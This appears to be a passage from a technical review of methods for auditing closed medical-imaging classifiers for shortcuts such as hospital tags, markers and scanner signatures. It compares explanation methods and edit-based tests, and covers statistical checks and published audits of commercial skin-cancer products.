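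Adebayo and colleagues called a model *spurious* if its score was above 0.85 for one of the artefacts. A *normal* model had to score below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class. The experiments therefore compare almost complete reliance on an artefact with almost none, but a real product may well fall between the two.

The score also counts only changed answers, so it would treat the negative image in DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap as showing no reliance.

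### Heatmaps of hand X-rays

The study tested four heatmap methods: Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. All four calculate how small changes in each pixel would affect the score, which requires access to the network's internals. The researchers compared heatmaps using the same kind of structural similarity index as Arun and colleagues, and treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

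They used this index in several measures. The *known-signal measure* compares a spurious model's heatmap of a tagged image with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag, so a high value is good. The *cause-for-concern measure* simulates a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only untagged images. It compares a spurious model's heatmaps with a normal model's, and a high value is bad because the heatmaps look alike and nothing would alert the user.

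The *false alarm measure* compares the same two models on tagged images. A high value means the normal model's heatmap looks like that of a model with a shortcut. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap directly with the ideal one. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
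| Cause for concern (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal heatmap (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

A bright tag on a heatmap was weak evidence that the model used the tag, because models that ignored the tag produced heatmaps about as close to the ideal. With the Gradient method, similarity to the ideal was 0.65 for models that relied on the tag and 0.56 for models that ignored it. On knee X-rays, the corresponding SmoothGrad values were 0.49 and 0.48. On the dog photographs, with the Gradient method, the models that ignored the tag scored higher than those that relied on it, at 0.76 against 0.71.

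Three values in the second row indicate only weak similarity, so the heatmaps of normal and spurious models did differ on untagged images. But Arun and colleagues found that separately trained copies of the same model also produce different heatmaps, and the measure does not separate this ordinary variation from the effect of the shortcut. An auditor also has no normal version of the closed model to compare it with. Adebayo and colleagues reasonably conclude that these heatmaps would not alert a user, though this row alone doesn't prove it.

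Stripes gave results similar to those for the tag. For blur, the known-signal values on hand X-rays were only 0.13 to 0.21, so the heatmaps did not reveal this artefact even when the researchers knew where to look.

### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. Their concepts included the finger joints, the wrist and the planted artefacts. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but did poorly on blur. It was also less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. But the scores for the ordinary hand concepts did not differ detectably between normal and spurious models, so they would not have revealed the tag to someone who hadn't thought to test for it.

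The last method estimates which training images most influenced the model's result on a given test image. When the model had the shortcut and the test image carried the tag, more of the top-ranked training images carried the tag too. This helps only a user who picks a tagged image and notices what the top-ranked images have in common. Another common check counts how many of the top-ranked images belong to the test image's class. That count was higher in models with the shortcut, so it could increase a user's confidence in a faulty model.

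### Two hundred participants

The team then asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. Only some were told explicitly about possible artefacts. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
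|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had been warned about possible artefacts and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. Without the warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, meaning participants were undecided. The training images lowered the normal model's rating just as much, so they seem to have made people more sceptical in general.

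SmoothGrad did slightly better than the study's conclusion suggests, because its users gave the normal model a median rating one point higher than the spurious model in both groups. But a one-point difference is a poor safeguard, and medians on a five-point scale are a crude measure. Radiologists might notice an odd mark on an X-ray more readily than these participants noticed one on a dog photograph, but the study did not test this.

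### Implications for surrogates

Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME, masking-based SHAP or a patch-based proxy. Their similarity values are therefore weak evidence of how often such surrogates would find a tag, but some of the reasons for failure apply beyond the methods they tested.

A local surrogate also needs an image that contains the artefact, because hiding segments cannot reveal the effect of a tag that isn't there. An auditor with a random sample of scans is better placed than the cause-for-concern measure assumes. If one scan in ten carries the tag, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one tagged scan. The auditor must also explain the right output. On a model that scores several diseases, a heatmap for pneumonia may not show a tag that affects only the score for an enlarged heart.

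In the appendix, the researchers describe testing several segmentation algorithms on tagged images. The algorithms isolated the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of the examples, and they were ineffective for the stripes and the blur. This bears directly on LIME, which depends on the same kind of algorithm. Telnoff and colleagues had similar trouble with small codes on scanned documents.

Patch-based proxies may work better for detecting an unsuspected local artefact. In the traffic study, the program searched all the test images for patches with misleadingly high scores, so nobody had to name the artefact first. A person would still have to recognise what the patches have in common, and the user study suggests that people find this difficult.

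Adebayo and colleagues used distilled surrogates, but only to save computation. To estimate the influence of training images, they trained a linear model to mimic each network, and the two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87. The linear model took the network's internal activations as input, so it would not have worked on a closed model.

### Tags, lines and occlusions in chest X-rays

Sun and colleagues included two methods that need no access to the model's internals. They trained classifiers on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, to detect an enlarged heart. They planted a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in the X-ray machine can cause, or a slanting dark area across the lower part of the image. Each artefact appeared in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive training images and in none of the negative ones.

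The test images contained the artefact in the same proportion. The more often it appeared, the better the classifiers seemed to perform, and at 100% their AUC was almost 1.

The researchers applied five methods to a ResNet-50: Guided Backprop, Grad-CAM, Gifsplanation, LIME and SHAP. Grad-CAM uses the activations of the last layers, and Gifsplanation generates altered images that change the model's answer. The sixth method, Attri-Net, is itself a classifier. It generates a map of the evidence for each disease, then computes a score from that map with a simple logistic regression.

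The main metric was *confounder sensitivity*:

confounder sensitivity = (artefact pixels among the top 10% of the heatmap) / (all artefact pixels)

A random heatmap would score about 0.1 and a perfect one 1, provided that the artefact covers no more than a tenth of the image. Sun and colleagues averaged the score over at most 100 images, using only those for which the classifier's answer changed when they added or removed the artefact. This confirms that the classifier relied on the artefact in each image, but it also selects the cases where the artefact had the greatest effect. At 100% contamination, some results are missing because no image met this condition.

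The second metric, the *normalised cross-correlation*, compares the heatmaps of the same image with and without the artefact. It should be high if the model ignores the artefact and fall as the model relies on it more.

SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal on both metrics. SHAP did very well on the tag but poorly on the vertical lines, for which only Attri-Net produced heatmaps that people could easily interpret. The paper plots these scores but does not list them. A later paper from the same project, *Attri-Net* (2024), gives figures for the tag. When half of the positive images contained the tag, Attri-Net's overall explanation for an enlarged heart had a confounder sensitivity of 0.747, and the text "CXR-ROOM1" was clearly legible in the explanation. Training the model to avoid the tag's region reduced the sensitivity to 0.002.

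Attri-Net's result has limited value for auditing a closed model, because it shows only that Attri-Net can reveal its own shortcuts. An auditor could train it as a proxy, but would then need to check whether the closed model had learned the same thing. Sun and colleagues suggest that Attri-Net and the ResNet-50 may have reached their decisions differently, although both had learned from the same contaminated data. SHAP heatmaps for the ResNet-50 tended to highlight only the artefact, while Attri-Net's also highlighted signs of an enlarged heart.

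### The version of SHAP they used

The study used SHAP's *partition explainer*, which divides the image into a hierarchy of regions, shares the credit for the score among the large regions, and then shares each region's credit among its parts. The results are Owen values, a variant of the Shapley values that Kernel SHAP estimates. According to the SHAP documentation, the explainer needs only a function that returns the model's outputs and a rule for masking the input. It can therefore explain a closed model that accepts altered images, and the auditor can limit the number of queries.

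Sun and colleagues attribute the difference between tags and lines to region size, since a small tag is more likely to fit entirely inside one region. *MRxaI* (2023), a study of brain scans, likewise notes that SHAP's explanations can't be finer than its smallest group of pixels. It also found that LIME's segments were generally larger than the relevant parts of the brain. This may help explain why LIME did worse than SHAP on chest X-rays.

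Low scores for thin lines may partly reflect how the metric treats SHAP's coarse regions, rather than a failure to detect the lines. As an invented example, suppose that SHAP's smallest regions are 28 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, and that a thin line runs from top to bottom. The regions containing the line cover 12.5% of the image, but the metric counts only the top 10%, so sensitivity would be about 0.8 even if SHAP ranked all these regions highest. With three lines in separate columns, the regions would cover 37.5% of the image and sensitivity would be about 0.27.

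### Reasons for the different verdicts

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Sun and colleagues knew which artefact they had planted, scored the heatmaps by its exact location, and used images in which it changed the model's answer. Their setup corresponds to Adebayo and colleagues' known-signal test, in which heatmaps also highlighted the visible tag. Sun and colleagues did not test whether someone unaware of the artefact would have noticed it, and they leave experiments with people to future work.

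Both studies also found problems with Guided Backprop. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, its confounder sensitivity was similar whether or not the model relied on the artefact. Adebayo and colleagues found that it had the best known-signal values but was also the most prone to false alarms.

The favourable verdict depends on methods that Adebayo and colleagues left out, and on visible artefacts. Sun and colleagues tested nothing like the blur. Their advice to prefer SHAP for a trained closed model is sound for small tags, but their results do not show that SHAP is reliable for thin lines, and they provide no evidence about scanner signatures.

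### Random heatmaps and hidden information

The metrics are also open to dispute. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, applied Adebayo and colleagues' measures to artificial heatmaps for images of simple shapes with a planted stripe. Some heatmaps were ideal, marking the stripe for spurious models and the shape for normal ones, and others were random noise.

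| Heatmaps | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | Explainer Divergence Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.823 |
| Ideal with added noise | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.702 |
| Random | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.512 |

A user could hardly tell from the first three columns that the random heatmaps were worthless. This objection is serious, but it may apply less to Adebayo and colleagues' own results. They estimated the similarity of two random images at below 0.00023, and their published values range from 0.13 to 0.88. The index can vary greatly with the scale of the heatmaps and the software's settings, so anyone using it should also report its value for random heatmaps.

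Cardozo and colleagues propose training a second classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model behind it is spurious. They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models for each artefact, used 70 of each to train this classifier, and tested it on explanations from the other 60. Its accuracy is the *Explainer Divergence Score*, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Watson and colleagues had shown that a classifier can tell two copies of a model apart by their explanations even without a planted difference. Using many models of each kind helps avoid mistaking such differences between individual models for the effect of the artefact.

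For Integrated Gradients heatmaps, the score ranged from 0.717 to 0.831 on dSprites, a set of simple flat shapes, and from 0.987 to 1.00 on 3dshapes, a set of rendered objects. Noise spread over the whole image scored lowest on both datasets. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even for images without the artefact from classes the artefact did not mark. People could see nothing suspicious in these heatmaps.

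Heatmaps can therefore contain information about a shortcut that people miss. But the second classifier was trained on models with the same planted artefact, so the artefact was new only to the human observer. The experiment also used toy images, and producing the heatmaps required access to the networks' internals. An auditor could try the same approach with masked heatmaps of many surrogate models, but would have to show that a classifier trained on surrogates also works on a model of unknown design.

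### Highlighted watermarks

More fundamentally, a highlighted tag may not show anything about what the model learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this in *Feature salience* (2026), using 9,600 photos of cats and dogs. They trained networks in three settings. In the *confounded* setting, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos. In the *balanced* setting it appeared on half of each, and in the third it never appeared.

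The confounded models used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images similar to their training images and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The balanced models scored 0.89 on both kinds of test images.

Clark and colleagues then used five heatmap methods to compare the average importance of the watermarked area with that of the whole image. In all three settings, the ratio was around 2 when a test image had the watermark and around 1 when it didn't. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the model came from the confounded or the balanced setting explained only 2 to 3%.

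Models trained without watermarks highlighted the watermark most. This is partly understandable, because the unfamiliar mark lowered their AUC from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half of the images had it. The balanced models are better evidence of false alarms, since the watermark hardly affected their performance but their heatmaps highlighted it almost as strongly as those of the confounded models.

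The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which does not use the model. In another test the researchers reversed the numerical coding of brightness, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and retrained the models. This did not change how the images looked, but three of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present. One of the three did so only for models trained on watermarked images.

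Clark and colleagues found a similar problem with lightness, which affects the whole image. They trained networks to distinguish animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animals and brightening half of the vehicles. The AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer matched the class. Yet for four of the five methods, the importance assigned to lightness depended mainly on how light the test image was and very little on whether the model had learned to use lightness.

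These results cast doubt on heatmaps of radiographs in which a bright metal marker stands out against a dark corner. In the COVID-19 audit, swapping the markers therefore gave much better evidence than seeing them highlighted in a heatmap.

The study did not test LIME or the partition explainer. Its five methods work backwards through the network from the output, and one of them, Gradient SHAP, works very differently from the partition explainer despite the similar name. LIME and the partition explainer mask parts of the image, which gives them some protection against this kind of false alarm. If the closed model ignores a marker, hiding it should leave the score unchanged, however bright the marker is. A badly chosen fill can still change the score, and random sampling adds noise. Repeating the three settings with LIME on X-rays would show how large these errors are.

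### Planted tags and real hospitals

Planted tags are easier to find than most real site differences because they usually look the same in every image and stand out. Clark and colleagues warn that conspicuous features can make explanation methods seem better than they are, and recommend benchmarks in which the informative features blend into the image.

Researchers also usually plant only one cue, such as a tag, whereas a real hospital's images may have a tag, a black border and a scanner signature together. If the closed model can use any one of these cues, hiding the tag changes little, for the same reason that masking failed with 50 redundant segments. A method that finds a lone planted tag every time could therefore miss the same tag in a real hospital's images.

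Researchers can also add a tag regardless of how ill the patient is, whereas real artefacts such as the PORTABLE tag are often associated with illness. Even a planted tag can become associated with a disease it was not meant to mark. In the later Attri-Net experiment, researchers added the tag only to images with enlarged hearts, but faint traces of its text also appeared in the explanation for oedema, which often accompanies an enlarged heart.

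The blurred background resembles a scanner signature more closely than Adebayo and colleagues' other artefacts do, but it is an imperfect substitute because it left the object sharp. The researchers could therefore define an ideal heatmap, whereas none exists for a signature that covers the whole picture.

Some experiments create the shortcut by selecting real images instead of editing them, as Achara and colleagues did with sex. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a training set in which every patient with a collapsed lung has a chest drain. An AI model examines X-rays marked with the patches where one learned feature is strongest, and judges whether that feature is a spurious cue. Its instructions mention the drains, so its task resembles that of the participants who knew about possible artefacts. Real drains vary in shape and position,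 as they would in an audit. But patients with drains differ from others in many ways, so the researchers no longer know exactly which difference the classifier has learned.

Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024) extended the design beyond X-rays to digital pathology, where a network divides a very large slide into tiles and gives each tile an attention weight. They tested whether maps of these weights reveal spurious correlations, but an auditor cannot obtain the weights from a closed model.

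### Measuring an audit's own error rates

Planted shortcuts are still useful for testing an auditor's procedure. If LIME cannot find an obvious tag in a proxy that relies on it almost completely, its failure to find one in the closed model is very little evidence that the model doesn't use one. The auditor can use this test to choose the segments, fill colour and number of queries before examining the closed model.

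The same test can measure the *false alarm rate*, the share of sound models that the audit wrongly flags. Adebayo and colleagues' false alarm measure is a similarity between heatmaps, not a rate. Calculating the rate requires a fixed rule, such as flagging a model if the tag is among the three most important segments in at least half of the tagged images.

Suppose an auditor trains 20 proxies with a planted tag and 20 without, adds the tag to the test images of both groups, and flags 18 of the first group and 3 of the second. The detection rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 15%. If 20 out of 200 commercial products relied on such a tag, the same rates would produce 18 correct flags and 27 false ones, so only 40% of the flagged products would have the shortcut. The false alarm rate is also a rough estimate, since with only 20 proxies trained without the tag, its 95% confidence interval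 is 3% to 38%.

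## Confirming a suspected shortcut on the original system

If a surrogate relies on a text tag, the auditor can test whether the closed model *f* also relies on it by editing the tag in real scans and comparing *f*'s outputs before and after. The surrogate only identifies the tag as a possible shortcut and is not used in this test.

### Four kinds of edit

The auditor can remove the artefact from scans that have it or add it to scans that don't. If *f* treats a PORTABLE tag as a sign of pneumonia, removing the tag should lower the score and adding it should raise it. Removal shows whether the tag affects the scores patients receive. Like masking, though, it can miss the tag's effect when *f* can rely on other cues instead. Adding the tag to a scan from another ward usually avoids this problem, because that scan also lacks the other cues.

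If auditors don't know what the artefact is, they can hide the part of the scan that shows the disease. If *f* still separates sick patients from healthy ones, it is using something outside the hidden area, which suggests a shortcut but doesn't identify it.

To test for a scanner signature, the auditor can give one site's scans the noise, sharpness or grey-level curve of another site's scans, then check whether their scores move towards the other site's. Almost any edit changes a score a little, so the auditor should write down the expected direction of change before running any of these tests.

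### Hiding the lungs or the optic disc

*Mask of Truth* tested the third kind of edit on DenseNet-121 networks that the researchers had trained themselves. They used 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained some of the networks on masked images, which an auditor cannot do with a closed model. An auditor who can only query the model can still run the test in which a network trained on whole X-rays received masked ones. *Mask of Truth* gives these results for fluid around the lungs.

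| Visible part of the X-ray | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything except the lungs | 0.86 |
| Only the lungs | 0.47 |
| Only a rectangle around the lungs | 0.91 |

The network did well on images without the lungs but no better than guessing on images of only the lungs. For comparison, a simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray projection reached 0.72.

These figures alone don't prove a shortcut. The fluid collects between the lung and the chest wall, so a tight outline of the lungs can leave it out, while the rectangle includes it. The researchers therefore asked a radiology resident to read masked images too. In images without lungs, the resident found only 2 of 35 cases of disease, and one of those was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the lungs are hidden. For most diseases, the network's AUC didn't drop sharply until the mask covered most of the image.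 Shortcuts are therefore quite likely, although the test doesn't show which ones.

The eye photographs came from Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 images from three cameras. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from how much of the optic disc its central hollow, or cup, takes up. The networks' results were much like those a sound model would produce. Networks trained and tested on images without the disc had an AUC of 0.58, or 0.44 when a whole rectangle around the disc was missing. With only the disc visible, the AUC was 0.78, higher than the 0.68 for whole images.

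The researchers then slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only. The AUC of the networks trained on discs rose to 1.0, although disc size is not in itself a sign of glaucoma. These networks had evidently learned to respond to size, or to the strip of retina that a larger visible area exposes. It is less certain whether the networks trained on whole photographs do the same.

The masking test worked on the X-rays because the suspicious cues lay outside the lungs and remained visible when the lungs were hidden. Disc size is a property of the disc itself, so hiding the disc removes both the shortcut and the signs of disease, and performance falls just as it would for a model that doesn't use the shortcut. An auditor who suspects a feature inside the diagnostic region has to change that feature and leave the rest of the region alone.

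### Removing and adding medical devices

Covering a pacemaker with a grey box adds a new artefact to the X-ray. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2024) instead removes the pacemaker with a diffusion model, an image generator that adds noise to the X-ray and then removes the noise step by step. A separate classifier that recognises pacemakers steers each step towards an image without one, and an automatic mask confines the changes to a small area. The steering uses the gradients of this classifier, meaning the calculated effect of each pixel on its output, so the method needs only scores from *f*.

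The team trained ResNet-18 networks on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive images contained the artefact. At 50%, the artefact was equally common in negative images, so it was useless as a shortcut. The team then edited new images and measured the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Disease and artefact | Positive training images with the artefact | Average change, ignoring direction | Fall after removal | Rise after addition |
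|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 100% | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| | 75% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

The changes grew with the bias in the training data, as expected. In the balanced pacemaker network, the edits still moved the score by an average of 0.12 in either direction, but the rises and falls nearly cancelled out. An auditor who ignored the direction of the changes might wrongly conclude that this network relied on pacemakers, though it had no reason to.

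The chest drain results show why an auditor should try both adding and removing a suspected feature. The researchers had deliberately created a shortcut based on drains. In the most biased network, adding a drain raised the score by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04, so an auditor who tested only removal would have nearly missed the shortcut. Removal may have had less effect because the generator left traces of the drain, or because the network recognised these patients in other ways.

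A generator can also learn correlations from its training data. If pacemakers and large hearts occur together in that data, the generator may shrink the heart while removing the pacemaker. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the steering classifier only on patients who had the disease. They designed the method for local artefacts, so it would need changes to handle a scanner signature.

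### Adding a disease from a typed description

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built an editor that adds a disease to a chest X-ray from a short text such as "right upper lobe mass". They added one disease to normal X-rays and checked whether a model's scores for other diseases rose. This shows whether the model treats one disease as a shortcut for another, but doesn't test for site-specific artefacts. They tested four models with public weights, but compared only the models' scores, so the same test would work on a closed model.

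All four models responded to diseases they should have ignored. In Ark+, a large chest X-ray model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. These percentiles are based on its scores for the whole collection.

Two readers examined 800 edited X-rays and judged about 93% of them realistic, but they judged no unedited X-rays to provide a baseline. For the six diseases that the team kept for the main test, the requested disease was visible in 89 to 99% of cases. However, an enlarged heart also appeared in 35 to 50% of the images meant to show something else, and in 92% of those meant to show oedema. A model that gives these images a higher score for an enlarged heart may therefore be right. Cooke and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the models' scores with how often the readers saw each disease.

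Two of the models also tended to report oedema on edited images, whatever disease the editor had added. The cause could be a shortcut, real signs of oedema in the edited images, or faint traces of the editing. Running the editor with an instruction that adds no disease would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Letting the classifier guide the edits

The methods described so far require the auditor to name what to change. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin lesion classifiers without this requirement in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023). The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

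A generator trained for each classifier turned a photograph into two similar images, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Two dermatologists examined thousands of images and recorded the differences without knowing which was which. Darker lesions were the most frequent difference for every classifier, in line with medical practice. The surrounding skin also differed, for example in brown spots, hair and pinkness.

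Training such a generator requires the gradients of the audited classifier, so an auditor can't train one directly for a closed model. But DeGrave and colleagues checked one of their findings with a test that needs only scores. They shifted the colour of 20,260 images by a fixed formula and recorded the change in each classifier's output. Making images pinker shifted predictions towards benign for a classifier called DeepDerm, whose score fell by up to 0.17 on average, and towards malignant for Scanoma, a smartphone app. Both results matched the dermatologists' earlier notes.

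The colour test is a useful template for auditing scanner signatures because it changes the whole image and needs no generator. An auditor could also train the generator on an open surrogate, note which features it changes, and test those features on *f*.

| Test | What the auditor needs to make the edits | What the auditor needs from *f* |
|---|---|---|
| *Mask of Truth*, masking | Outlines of the lungs or optic disc | Scores |
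| Weng and colleagues, removing or adding devices | A generator and a classifier that recognises the device | Scores |
| Cooke and colleagues, adding disease | A generator that accepts text | Scores |
| DeGrave and colleagues, benign and malignant versions | A generator trained together with *f* | Gradients |
| DeGrave and colleagues, colour shift | A formula | Scores |

### When the edit itself changes the answer

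An edit may mislead a model simply by making the image look unfamiliar, as with the pasted patches in the traffic study. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* shows how large this effect can be in a skin cancer classifier trained on a public collection where 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones contained coloured calibration patches.

When the researchers pasted such patches next to 361 malignant lesions, the share of these cancers that the classifier detected fell from 0.886 to 0.191. They then used an inpainting network to replace the patches in the training images with artificial skin, and retrained the classifier. The retrained classifier could not have learned that patches mean "benign", yet pasting them in still reduced its detection rate from 0.839 to 0.512. Much of the original drop may therefore have come from the strange appearance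 of the edited images.

The researchers also checked whether the pasted patches had covered something important. Filling the same spots with artificial skin caused no comparable drop, so the patches' location didn't explain the original drop. This control is useful, but artificial skin looks ordinary, unlike a bright disc, so we can't tell from it how the classifier would react to any bright, unfamiliar object.

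A good control edit should match the suspicious one in everything except the feature under test. For a metal letter "L", the control could be a piece of metal of the same size and brightness, pasted in the same place with the same software, but not shaped like a letter. If the suspected shortcut is any metal in the corner, the control has to be something other than metal, such as a text label that both hospitals use. When the auditor uses a generator to remove an object, the control can be to remove a harmless object of similar size.

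The realism of edited X-rays is hard to measure. Cooke and colleagues compared theirs with real follow-up X-rays of patients who had developed the disease within two years. The edited X-rays were closer to the originals than the real follow-ups were when measured with one image network, but further away when measured with another.

Real paired scans avoid the problem because both images are genuine. If two devices image the same patient, a consistent difference in *f*'s scores must come from the devices or from whatever else changed between the scans. Pathologists can easily make such pairs by scanning one glass slide on two scanners. Paired X-rays and CT scans are scarce because a second scan exposes the patient to more radiation, and the patient may have moved or become sicker between scans. Some hospitals keep a CT scanner's raw measurements and can process them twice with different settings.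 The two images then show exactly the same anatomy, but comparing them tests the effect of the software, not the detector.

The two images in a real pair also differ in every way the devices do, so they can show that *f* responds to the scanner but not whether noise, sharpness or a printed tag is responsible. As in the regression on scanner records, the auditor should include healthy patients, in case one device shows the disease less clearly.

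### A paired test on 400 scans

Suppose an auditor suspects that *f* treats a certain marker as a sign of disease. The auditor takes 400 scans, each from a different healthy patient and correctly classified as negative by *f*, and makes two copies of each. The auditor adds the marker to one copy and a control patch of the same size, in the same place, to the other. In this invented example, the marker flips 48 scans to positive and the control patch flips 12, with 8 scans flipping under both.

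| | Control flips the scan | Control doesn't flip the scan |
|---|---|---|
| **Marker flips the scan** | 8 | 40 |
| **Marker doesn't flip the scan** | 4 | 348 |

The 8 scans that flip under both edits and the 348 that never flip say nothing about which edit is stronger. The evidence lies in the other 44. If the marker were no more effective than the control, about 22 of these would flip only under the marker and 22 only under the control. *McNemar's test* measures how far the real split, 40 to 4, is from an even one:

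(40 − 4)² / (40 + 4) = 1,296 / 44 ≈ 29.5

If the two edits were equally effective, a value this large would occur about 6 times in 100 million, so chance is not a credible explanation.

The marker flips the prediction on 12% of the scans and the control on 3%, a difference of 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 6 to 12). Without the control, the auditor would have attributed all 12% to the marker. The experiments with planted shortcuts used this uncorrected rate as the spurious score, with a threshold of 0.85. A score of 0.12 is far below that, but such a shortcut could still affect many patients.

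With enough scans, even a trivial effect is statistically significant. If 240 out of 40,000 scans flipped only under the marker and 160 only under the control, McNemar's statistic would be 16, which is also very unlikely to arise by chance. But the flip rates would differ by only 0.2 percentage points. The auditor should decide in advance how large a difference would matter in practice.

If *f* returns scores, the auditor should also compare the changes in log-odds for each scan, because a count of flips misses changes that don't cross the threshold.

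### Testing many suspects

Surrogates often suggest several possible shortcuts. If an auditor tests 20 harmless features separately and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold for each feature to 0.25%, which raises the required McNemar statistic from about 3.8 to about 9.1. The marker in the example still passes easily. The count must include every feature that the auditor tested on *f*, including any left out of the final report.

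The auditor should also choose the suspected shortcuts using different scans from those in the final test. Suppose the auditor tries 20 harmless patches on the same 50 scans, and each patch flips the classifier's prediction on 3% of scans on average. There is roughly a 73% chance that at least one patch will flip at least four of the 50 predictions, or 8%. If the auditor picked that patch and reported its result from the same scans, it would look like a shortcut. On new scans, its rate would probably fall back to about 3%.

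Scans of one patient resemble each other, so they should all go into the same group. If the surrogate flagged a marker because of a few odd scans, the test should exclude those scans.

### When a surrogate saves queries

In the 400-scan example, the auditor queries each original scan once, plus two edited copies of it for each suspected shortcut. Testing one shortcut takes 1,200 queries, and testing 20 takes 400 + 20 × 800 = 16,400. A surrogate that narrows the list to three reduces this to 2,800, not counting the queries used to build the surrogate.

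| Approach | Queries for the surrogate | Queries for the final test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 20 suspects directly | 0 | 16,400 | 16,400 |
| Proxy selects three | 0 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| LIME on 30 scans selects three | 30,000 | 2,800 | 32,800 |
| Distilled surrogate, 50,000 new queries, selects three | 50,000 | 2,800 | 52,800 |
| Distilled surrogate, stored scores, selects three | 0 | 2,800 | 2,800 |

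Using a proxy or a set of stored scores saves many queries, provided that the surrogate doesn't drop the real shortcut from the list. LIME at 1,000 queries per scan takes about twice as many queries as testing all 20 suspects. A small pilot would take fewer than either. Trying the 20 suspects on 50 scans takes 2,050 queries, and testing the best three on 400 new scans brings the total to 4,850. The pilot could miss a weak shortcut, especially if *f* returns only labels.

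If the auditor already has a short list of obvious suspects, such as tags and markers visible in the scans, it makes sense to test them directly. The surrogate is more useful when nobody knows what to look for. In that case, the 30,000 queries for LIME serve to identify the suspects.

### Tests on commercial products

Researchers have tested at least one marketed imaging product by submitting edited images. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) examined Moleanalyzer-pro, a skin cancer classifier sold by the German company FotoFinder, in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. They digitally added scale bars from each of six manufacturers to images of 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas). Including the unmarked originals, this made 910 images, fewer than the 1,000 evaluations that *Mask of Truth* used for a single SHAP heatmap.

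Without scale bars, the product correctly cleared 87.9% of the moles. Four of the six scale bars reduced this to between 0% and 43.9%. With the worst one, the product raised a false alarm for every mole. The share of melanomas it detected didn't change significantly.

The other two scale bars caused no significant drop, so they serve as a rough control: adding just any scale bar was apparently not enough to mislead the product. This doesn't prove that the product had learned a shortcut, since the four harmful bars may simply have looked unfamiliar to it. A shortcut is plausible, though, because rulers appear more often beside malignant lesions in the public skin collection used in the calibration patch study. The cause makes little difference to patients, and Winkler and colleagues recommend leaving scale bars out of images meant for such software.

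An earlier study, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), examined the same kind of question for violet surgical ink. It also used a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe.

The dermatology audit by DeGrave and colleagues included two smartphone apps for the general public, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The researchers unpacked the apps' Android installation files and found the complete models inside, so anyone who did the same could access them. For a third classifier, ModelDerm, they had to use public weights from 2018. Its developers declined to share a newer version because they planned to commercialise it, and the developers of several other well-known classifiers also refused to release their weights.

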